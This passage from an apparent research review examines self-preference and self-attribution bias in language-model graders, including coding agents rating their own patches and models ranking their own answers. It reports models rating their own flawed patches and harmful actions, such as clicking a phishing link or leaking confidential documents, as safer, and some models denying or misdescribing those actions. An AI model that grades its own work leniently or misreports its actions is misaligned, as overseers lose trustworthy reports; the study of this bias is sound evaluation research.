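All three studies find that models treat the same content more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. The MMLU study covers the most methods of measuring confidence, but it uses answers the models didn't choose. The latitude study shows an unwarranted boost in confidence for answers the models did choose, but mostly on one narrow kind of question. Tsui's study shows that models leave errors uncorrected, but it doesn't measure confidence.

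Merely telling a model that it wrote an answer has much less effect. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models a proposed answer with a line crediting it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Across 40 model versions, answers scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when credited to the model itself than when credited to another model. The effect on correction was smaller still. In the closest comparison, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so no difference could be detected. On harder public questions, the final accuracy of 18 versions differed by only 0.11 percentage points between the two labels (95% interval −1.25 to 1.45).

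This seems to conflict with the latitude study, where changing the wording was enough to remove the boost. One possible explanation is that the boost depends on the answer appearing in the model's own turn, and that an explicit statement can cancel it but can't create much of it alone. A test that varied position and wording independently would show whether this is right, and whether removing the boost requires moving the answer to the user's turn.

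It is less clear how far these results apply to the newest models. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, found no general rise in confidence as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro elaborated on their own answers, but used only 15 questions per model. Extended reasoning nearly removes the blind spot on Tsui's mathematics problems, where a model can work through the steps again. It may help less with facts that a model can only recall. The o1-preview model reasons before it answers, but it still stuck to its answers about latitude when they were visible.

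## Coding agents that rate their own patches

A coding agent is a language model that works on software with little supervision. It reads files, writes a change to the code (a patch) and submits it. Developers often have the same model review the patch before submitting it. The easiest way is to ask in the same conversation, which also takes little extra computation because the system can reuse what it computed for the earlier text. Code is also useful for research on graders because a project's tests can show whether a patch works.

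In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate patches and other actions, and varied where in the conversation the rated item appeared. They define self-attribution bias as a model rating the same item more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own work.

### Where the patch appears and who wrote it

The study used three formats:

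- *New context.* A user's message contains the patch, with no earlier conversation and no named author. This is the baseline.
- *Previous turn.* The patch appears in the assistant's turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- *Same turn.* The user asks for a patch and a rating together, and the model gives both in one reply.

Khullar and colleagues also varied which model actually wrote the patch. In some runs the grader had written it (an on-policy test), and in others another model had (an off-policy test). The MMLU experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used inserted answers, so it couldn't show whether models treat output they actually generated differently.

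The same model rates the same patch in every format, so a difference between the ratings cannot be due to the patch's quality or to a false belief that caused a bug.

### The correctness experiment

Khullar and colleagues measured correctness with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from software projects on GitHub. They sampled issues that a weaker model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had failed to solve, because most patches for easier issues would pass, leaving few errors for a grader to find. Each model received an issue with the relevant code and had one attempt to write a patch. The researchers counted a patch as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's official tests.

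Graders rated correctness on a ten-point scale, where 3 or 4 meant that the patch would fail most tests and 9 or 10 meant that it should pass them all. AUROC measures how often a correct patch was rated above an incorrect one, counting ties as half. When the grader saw its own patches in a new context, AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. When a different model had written the patch, AUROC was 0.99 in both of the formats that present the patch as the grader's own.

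Khullar and colleagues don't make clear which model did the grading. They name Claude Sonnet 4 in the text, but in the caption of the accompanying figure they describe GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. They also report a same-turn result for another model's patches, although they say elsewhere that they don't present such results.

The ambiguity affects only the comparison between 0.89 and 0.99. If the caption is right, the two figures come from different graders, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at this task. If the text is right, the same grader rated different patches, and GPT-5's patches may be easier to judge. The fall from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 on a model's own patches is unaffected, because the grader and the author are the same throughout.

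### Uneven gains and approval thresholds

A uniform rise in the ratings would have left AUROC unchanged. It fell because incorrect patches gained more than correct ones.

The scale may be part of the reason, since a correct patch already rated 9 can gain only one point, while an incorrect patch rated 3 can gain seven. A model that has just written a patch may also rate it using the same reading of the issue, whereas in a new context it has to read the issue again. Reusing the first reading would make little difference if it was right, but would hide the error if it was wrong. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

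To see how uneven rating increases affect an approval rule, suppose a model rates ten patches, and presenting them as its own work raises the rating of each correct patch by one point and each incorrect patch by three.

| Format | Ratings of five correct patches | Ratings of five incorrect patches | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New context | 9, 9, 8, 8, 7 | 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 | 9, 7, 6, 5, 5 | 0.92 |

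In the new context, a developer who approves everything rated 7 or higher accepts all the correct patches and none of the incorrect ones. In the other format, the same rule also approves two of the five incorrect patches, so the false positive rate rises from zero to 40%. A threshold of 8 still admits one of them. Only a threshold of 10 excludes all the incorrect patches, and it also rejects three of the five correct ones. Moving the threshold would have corrected a uniform rise in ratings, but here an incorrect patch is rated at least as high as three of the correct ones.

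### Fixed outputs and fresh outputs

Khullar and colleagues had the models rate their own and one another's patches, and calculated the average difference between the previous-turn rating and the new-context rating for each pair of grader and author. The large increases occurred mostly when a model rated its own patch. Placing another model's patch in the grader's turn often changed the rating little. The format alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the models must be responding to something about their own output, perhaps a recognisable style or how closely the patch matches what the model would have written anyway.

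This means a test can be accurate for the patches in it and still mislead a developer about how the grader will perform in use. A typical test set contains stored outputs from people or other models, with known verdicts. A developer might place these in the assistant's turn, ask for ratings, find an AUROC of 0.99 and set an approval threshold. In use, the agent would rate patches it had just written. It would give incorrect patches higher ratings than it did in the test, so more of them would pass the threshold than the developer expected.

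A test set of stored outputs can reveal the bias if the model under test wrote the outputs and sees them in the format used in practice. In the previous-turn format, Khullar and colleagues inserted patches that the grader had written earlier, and the bias still appeared. Such a set goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

Models sometimes also favour actions they did not generate. In one set of computer-use scenarios, where a model handles emails, links and system notices through tools, models rated actions as less risky when these appeared to be their own, even though the researchers had prepared every action in advance. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported a 20% reduction in perceived risk for a phishing link that the researchers had forced the model to click. By contrast, when models rated the harmfulness of essays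 they had not written, seven of the ten were harsher on average towards the essays that appeared to be their own. The effect was also weaker and less consistent on multiple-choice questions than on code.

Average shifts can hide extreme cases. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when it had apparently made the disclosure itself. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common. In the computer-use scenarios, the researchers excluded cases in which a model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one. This probably makes the bias look somewhat larger than it would across all cases, because a model that disowns a harmful action is not being lenient about it.

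For insecure patches, the same formats lowered the models' ratings of security risk and in one setting made approval five times as likely.

### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed graders insecure patches in a new context and credited them to the grader, to another model or to nobody. A model's average ratings under these labels usually differed by at most half a point out of ten. Satla and Nagaraj also found that labels had a small effect, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that explicit labels shifted the scores of ten judges.

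A developer who tests for favouritism using only labels could therefore miss the larger effect. Anthropic tests whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a bias of under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the label has little effect on their ratings, but it doesn't show how either model would rate a transcript it had just produced.

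Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning when rating security risk did not consistently reduce the bias. A model that rates a patch without running it may only find more reasons to approve it, whereas the reasoning models given Tsui's mathematics problems reworked them.

### Ratings are not probabilities

Khullar and colleagues measured how well ratings separate correct from incorrect patches and how far the ratings move. They did not measure calibration in the strict sense. They do use the word, for a quantity they call the separation gap:

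separation gap = mean rating of failing patches − mean rating of passing patches

The gap measures a form of discrimination, and a gap close to zero means that the two groups receive similar ratings. A rating of 8 out of 10 does not mean that 80% of such patches will pass, so the ratings can't be compared with the pass rate as probabilities. The result shows that a model's ratings of its own fresh patches are less informative, but not whether the model is overconfident in them or by how much.

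In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. A separate reviewing agent, built on the same model, then received the task and the finished patch and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could explore the code but not run it.

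| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

These reviewers did little better than guessing, even though they worked in a new context, the condition in which Khullar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.99. The models and tasks differ, and patches written in one attempt may fail in more obvious ways than patches from an agent that has explored the code and revised its work. Still, the result shows that a new context does not reliably produce an AUROC of 0.99. Removing the bias only restores a grader's ordinary ability, which can be poor on hard tasks.

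Kaddour and colleagues also compared how models rated their own patches and another model's patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average rating of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models preferred GPT's patches, which were also correct more often over the full 100 tasks. GPT's favouritism may therefore partly reflect good judgement. GPT's ECE was 0.38 on its own patches and 0.44 on Gemini's, and Gemini's was 0.56 on both. This is weak evidence because there were so few patches, but the results don't suggest that graders in a new context are worse calibrated on their own work.

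### Longer tasks and the new-context remedy

Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They did not study sessions with many turns or sessions where the software summarises a long transcript to shorten it. As a remedy, they suggest copying the action and any necessary transcript into a new context and asking for the rating there. This takes more compute than a follow-up question because the model has to process the text again.

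Agents also miss many of their own errors on longer tasks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands. To test each agent's first complete solution, the researchers replayed its commands up to that point in a clean environment and ran the official tests. Nearly all the agents then checked their work, often by running tests of their own. The agents detected 61% of the incorrect solutions. Only 52% of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were correct, while 93% of those that failed were wrong. The agents did all their checking within the original session, so the study can't show how much a new context would have helped.

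*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compares an agent's own verdicts with those of a separate judge over long runs. On a task whose success criteria were visible in the transcript, the agent mistook stagnation for progress at a rate of 0.50, while the judge's rate was zero. When the criteria were hidden, the rates were 0.56 for the agent and 0.44 for the judge. The separate judge therefore helped much more when it could check the work against visible criteria.

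A clean test of the remedy would have the same model review the same outputs with the same prompt, once in the original session and once in a new one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model of multi-agent systems, calls for this test and describes the advantage of a new context as "plausible and not established". The correctness experiment on SWE-bench comes close to such a test, but only for short conversations.

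*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a similar test with longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in the original session or in a new one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 28.6% in the new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The new session did clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

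This is weak evidence against the remedy. Song excluded one of the three runs of the original-session review because its records might not have been real model output. With that run included, the advantage of a new session would have been significant. The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the original request. Most importantly, the errors were planted, which will understate how much a new context helps if the bias is strongest for mistakes that a model has made itself.

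Models can find many of their own mistakes when they see their work in a new prompt. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each its own solutions to 116 programming problems in a new prompt and asked it to correct them without running the code. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 failed programs and broke 6 that had worked. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 3 of its 10 failed programs and broke 3 others.

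A different model may review work no better than the same model in a new session. A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reported no significant difference in F1 between GPT-5.4 and a new session of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 30 pieces of work, although the two found partly different errors.

The reviewers' instructions also affect calibration. When Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT's estimates fell equally for correct and incorrect patches, so it was no better at telling them apart. The other two models' estimates fell more for incorrect patches, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

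An engineering post from Anthropic reports a similar problem with agents that built whole applications over several hours. The agents praised their own mediocre work, and moving the evaluation to a separate agent did not by itself remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but then justified approving the work anyway. Making it strict enough took several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its instructions, but according to the post, this was still far easier than making the original agent critical of its own work.

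## Self-preference after controlling for quality and difficulty

The coding experiments showed a grader the same patch in different positions, so the patch's quality could not explain the change in its rating. Most research on self-preference instead shows a grader its own answer beside another model's, with no authors named, and asks it to pick the better one. A grader that often picks its own answer may be biased, but it may also have written the better answer, or misjudged a hard question both when answering and when grading.

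### Recognition and familiarity

The claim that models favour their own text became prominent with Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary alongside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model to choose the better summary and to identify the one it had written. All three models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time.

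To test whether self-recognition leads to self-preference, the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were right more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference had risen along with their accuracy. The same trend held for models trained on unrelated comparisons, such as which summary contained more vowels. Those that recognised their own text better also preferred it more.

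Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation and that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. Their evidence of bias was only indirect. When two models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one model must have overrated its own. The weaker models also graded erratically. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 58% of GPT-3.5's choices and 89% of Llama 2's.

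*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed an explanation that doesn't require a model to recognise its own text. Language models may prefer text that is easy for them to predict, as their own text usually is. The standard measure is perplexity, which is lower when the text is easier for the model to predict. In a set of conversations where people had voted for the better of two answers, most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves.

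GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference, but its perplexities were not available. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues use the difference, 0.52, as their measure of bias, but it doesn't fully separate bias from quality. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and many of the other 278 were probably close calls or careless votes, where even an unbiased grader would disagree with people more often.

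Later work suggests that familiarity only partly explains self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had graders check answers against lists of criteria and expressed self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. Among the answers each grader found easiest to predict, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming problems, it reached 1.88 for answers the grader recognised as its own.

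### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-preference on tasks with known answers. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven graders from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each grader saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

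Models that answered more questions correctly picked their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. They were also better graders, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Much of their self-preference was therefore justified. On MATH500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B picked its own, its answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

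That last figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a grader that always picks its own answer will be right 95% of the time if that answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs. The cases where the grader's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right are more informative. In those cases, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they tended to prefer it to the other model's correct answer.

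Many grading tasks have no answer key. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three other models as a neutral reference. It scores self-preference as the share of pairs in which a grader prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the panel prefers that answer. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, slightly underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 70B. It preferred its own in 52.3% of pairs, while the panel preferred Qwen's in 54.5%. Using Llama's preferences as the reference would suggest mild favouritism by Qwen instead, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of pairs.

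The panel matches human preferences more closely on average than on individual pairs. Across 100 pairs, the panel preferred one model's answers 66% of the time and human annotators preferred them 63% of the time, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74 pairs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the panel score was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more strongly, because the two studies measure different things. The panel score averages over all answer pairs, and a strong model has the worse answer in fewer of them. Splitting the bias into its parts reveals another problem with the panel score, which affects weak models most.

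### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measure a grader's vote as the probability it gives to its own answer being the better of two. They average this vote separately over two kinds of pairs:

- *Deserved self-preference* is the average vote for its own answer when that answer really is better.
- *Unearned self-preference* is the average vote for its own answer when that answer is worse.

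Let a be the share of pairs in which the grader's own answer is better. Its bias is its average vote for itself minus a, which works out as:

bias = (1 − a) × unearned self-preference − a × (1 − deserved self-preference)

The first product measures how much the grader votes for its own answers when they are worse, and the second measures how much it votes against them when they are better. Suppose its answer is better in 60% of pairs, and its average vote for itself is 0.9 in those pairs and 0.4 in the rest. The first product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the second is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06, and the bias is the difference, 0.10.

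Under this formula, a grader with no preference can seem biased. A grader that picks at random gives its own answer 0.5 on average, whether that answer is better or worse, so its bias is 0.5 − a. If its answers are better in only 8% of pairs, the bias is 0.42, almost exactly the score that Chen, Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5 0.5B. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed that comparison, the model's average vote for its own losing answers was 49.8%. Its apparent self-preference is what one would expect from a model that can't tell the answers apart and usually writes the worse one.

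### Replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's

Stronger graders don't choose at random, but they may still grade badly on the questions they answered badly. A grader that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, whichever model wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore define self-preference as how much more probability a grader gives to its own inferior answer than to a similarly inferior answer from another model.

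To measure it, they take a question on which the grader's answer was worse than a rival's. They record the grader's vote for its own answer against the rival's. Then they replace the grader's answer with a wrong or inferior answer from a third model, keep the question and the rival's answer the same, and record the vote again:

excess = vote for own wrong answer − vote for another model's wrong answer

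If several other models also failed on the question, they average the votes for those models' answers. In the example above, suppose the grader's vote for another model's worse answers is 0.35. The excess is 0.05. Only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 of the 0.16 in unearned credit depends on the grader having written the answer.

The team applied this control to four earlier studies of self-preference, including one by Panickssery and colleagues and two by Chen and others. The table gives the results for the three tasks with known answers. Each cell shows the excess in percentage points, followed in brackets by the average vote for the grader's own wrong answer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant excess (p < 0.05).

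| Grader | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.5 (48.1) | 2.8* (53.9) | −0.4 (50.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 (49.7) | 10.3* (52.8) | 6.6* (45.0) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 (35.7) | 12.9* (60.0) | 6.9* (25.8) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4* (49.1) | 17.1* (67.6) | 0.5 (15.3) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.0* (54.1) | 19.3* (62.0) | 10.3* (25.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 (30.6) | −12.6 (18.7) | −0.3 (28.0) |
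| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 (32.9) | 0.3 (35.5) | 1.0* (29.6) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 (28.3) | 7.3* (46.8) | 6.5* (37.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 (21.4) | 23.3* (65.4) | 9.0* (38.7) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.6 (40.8) | −5.9 (33.9) | 0.0 (22.9) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.4 (42.7) | 0.9 (43.2) | 8.4* (41.0) |

On the mathematics problems, the excess is significant for only two of the eleven graders, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B. On MMLU, it is significant for all five Qwen models and both of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen2.5 72B is the only grader with a significant excess on all three tasks. On MMLU, it gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0%, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. This model makes few mistakes, so the samples are small, with 20 wrong answers on MATH500, 50 on MMLU and 45 on MBPP+.

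Open-ended tasks show a similar link between model size and the excess. When Qwen2.5 models judged responses to general instructions, the excess was about zero for the three smallest (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters), 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. Gemma 2 9B had an excess of 22.9 points here, though it had none on the tasks with known answers. On translation and truthfulness, a significant excess of between 3 and 12 points remained for all six combinations of grader and task.

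The result was the opposite on news summaries, the task where self-preference was first claimed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more than their own losing summaries. This may reflect a difference in quality rather than a bias against their own summaries. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may well be better than GPT-4's.

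#### What the 89.6% means

Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results with the figure 89.6%, but describe it in two ways. In the abstract, it could be read as the share of self-preference found in the cases that remain significant. In the introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to graders' uncertainty, and the detailed results support this wording. For each grader and dataset, the team calculated the percentage by which the excess was smaller than the original vote. This reduction averages 89.6% over the 50 combinations that remain after leaving out the news summaries, so a grader's vote for another model's wrong answer was, on average, about 90% of its vote for its own.

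The reductions behind this average differ widely between graders. When a grader prefers other models' wrong answers to its own, its reduction is more than 100%, which raises the average. Capping these cases at 100% lowers the average to 85%. Including the news summaries, 28 of the 54 combinations kept a significant excess, with an average reduction of 75%. So even where self-preference is real, most of the grader's tendency to vote for its own wrong answer has another cause.

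#### How far the control can be trusted

The replacement answer should be as bad as the grader's own, but the researchers know only that both lost to the same rival. They therefore tried two stricter versions of the comparison on the tasks with known answers. One kept only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the grader, and the other used only the two models closest to the grader in accuracy. With the same wrong answer, the average excess over the three tasks was 8 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 12 for Qwen2.5 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. With the two closest models, it was still 8 points for Qwen2.5 72B, but only 4 for Qwen2.5 32B and 2 for Llama 3.3 70B, both within the margin of error. For four of the remaining graders, the estimate changed sign depending on the version. The evidence for an excess in Qwen2.5 72B is fairly solid, but small effects in other models could easily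 be artefacts of the matching.

The version with identical wrong answers also narrows down the cause of self-preference. In the main version, a grader may prefer its own B to another model's C because it falsely believes the answer is B. When both wrong answers are B, the false belief applies equally to both, so any remaining excess must come from the explanation around the answer. The grader might find its own style familiar, or might be convinced by the same faulty reasoning that misled it before.

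The control explains a grader's errors but doesn't remove them. When Qwen2.5 72B grades MMLU answers, it still gives other models' wrong answers a 43% chance of being better than a right one. The control also covers only pairs in which the grader's own answer lost, so the excess suggests misplaced confidence in wrong answers but doesn't fully measure calibration.

#### Reasoning before the verdict

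Chen, Wei and colleagues found that graders picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and least often when they used extended reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with their control and found the benefit inconsistent. On MMLU, reasoning reduced the excess from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B and from 17.1 to 10.3 for Qwen2.5 32B. On MATH500, it increased the excess from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B.

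Reasoning can make a grader more accurate on both its own and other models' answers without making it less biased towards its own. If its votes for other models' wrong answers fall by a larger proportion than its votes for its own wrong answers, it makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them favour its own answers.

### Recent models that rank medical answers

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked during their work. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without being shown which model had written each one.

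The team compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight did so, including those whose answers the others ranked among the worst. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and conversation length had no clear effect.

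Every grader ranks the same answer, so writing good answers does not by itself raise a model's measured self-preference. But the comparison cannot distinguish a model that favours its own answers from one that applies the same opinions to every answer. Suppose one model rates drug A as the best treatment and the other seven rate drug B as the best. The first model recommends A and ranks its own answer at the top, while the others rank it near the bottom. This counts as self-preference, even though the first model would have ranked any answer that recommended A just as highly. The same problem arises when models differ on how long or how cautious a good answer should be.

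Ansari and colleagues show that today's models rate their own answers higher than other models rate them, which matters to anyone who builds a medical benchmark with a single grader. They did not test whether models gave similar credit to other models' answers with the same content, and the rankings have no answer key to show which grader was right. Their result also can't show how much of the gap would remain under the control used by Roytburg and colleagues.

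### Choices that carry no writing style

Another way to separate these causes is to remove the text, as Chae, Kim and colleagues did in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model selected 20 as the most useful and repeated the task 30 times. No model wrote a story, so the choices contain none of the model's own wording.

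The choices still differed recognizably between models. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the model behind it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. If models prefer whatever resembles their own output, they could have favored their own selections on that basis.

All ten models then rated all 300 selections on four qualities, using scales from 1 to 7, with no information about the source. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.86, while Qwen3.6-35B rated its own selections 0.90 points lower. But nearly every grader gave high scores to the selections by Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, so these two may have made better selections.

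Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for how strict each grader is and how good each model's selections are. Across all ten graders, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. The estimate was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given everything almost the same score.

Two graders that hardly distinguished between selections could create an appearance of self-preference, probably for the same reason as the coin-flipping grader. If a model chooses poorly but gives every selection a similar score, its score for its own work will look generous compared with the scores other graders give that work.

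A further analysis kept all ten graders and allowed self-preference to vary between them. The average was no longer significantly different from zero, but its 95% interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44 points, and self-preference varied a good deal between graders. Some may favour their own choices while others undervalue theirs, so these results do not show that every grader is impartial.

### The effect of stated authorship

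In a second experiment, the same team told graders who had supposedly made each selection. For each grader, they found 40 pairs, each with one of its own selections and one of another model's, that it had scored nearly equally in the blind test. They then presented every selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the choice of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

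The label raised scores by 0.43 points on average when it credited the grader instead of another model. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points), and the label worked equally well on both kinds of selection. Comparison with the blind scores shows where the gap came from:

| Pattern | Graders | Example | Labelled as own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own raised, others' lowered | 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
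| Own raised only | 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Others' lowered only | 1 | GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Both lowered | 1 | Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

So for most of these graders, labeling an answer as another model's also distorts the score. An operator who wants a neutral rating should not tell the grader who wrote the answer.

These results seem to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that telling a grader it wrote a patch hardly changes its score. Part of the conflict disappears when the effects are put on a common scale, as in the last column, which divides each effect by the range of possible scores.

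| Study | What the graders rated | Effect of the label | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Choices of story ingredients | 0.43 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 7% |
| Khullar and colleagues | Security risk of patches | Usually at most 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10 | At most 5% |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | 0.20 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Satla and Nagaraj | Proposed answers | 0.105 on a seven-point scale | 2% |

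The effect that Chae and colleagues found for story ingredients is the largest, but by less than a factor of ten. Their experiment was well suited to detecting it because it applied both labels to the same selections and collected 4,800 ratings. Khullar and colleagues called the label's effect weak compared with the effect of authorship implied by the conversation.

The tasks also differ in how easily a grader can check the answer. A grader can look for a security flaw in a patch's code. It has no comparable way to check whether 20 story ingredients are original, so it may rely more on other information in the prompt when grading them. The experiment with research proposals partly fits this explanation. After another model had rewritten the proposals in a uniform style, crediting them to the grader raised scores for novelty by 0.24 points and excitement by 0.21, but had no significant effect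 on expected effectiveness. Feasibility scores fell by 0.12, so the label does not simply raise all scores. A direct test would have the same graders score a checkable task and a matter of taste, with the same labels on both.

Labels that name a particular model also let that model's reputation affect the grader's choice. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to choose between texts that the three had written. Gemini chose its own text 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% of the time with correct labels. Gemini's name also lowered the scores of texts that Gemini had not written. Claude's score fell from 60% under its own name to 18.5% under Gemini's.

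Reputation may explain why names have had varied effects on self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on news summaries from two datasets. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries labeled with their own names. On the other, and for Llama 2 on both, the swap made no clear difference. In the medical rankings, showing the names reduced self-preference by 0.09 positions, from 1.22. Hiding names from a grader prevents reputation from affecting its verdicts, but it did not remove self-preference in the medical rankings.

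## Whether a model knows more than others about its own correctness

The argument for letting a model grade its own answers is that it has information an outside grader can't see. For example, the model may have assigned nearly all its probability to one answer or spread it over three, and the written answer can look the same in both cases. If this information helps predict whether the answer is right, the model might predict its own mistakes better than an equally capable outside grader could.

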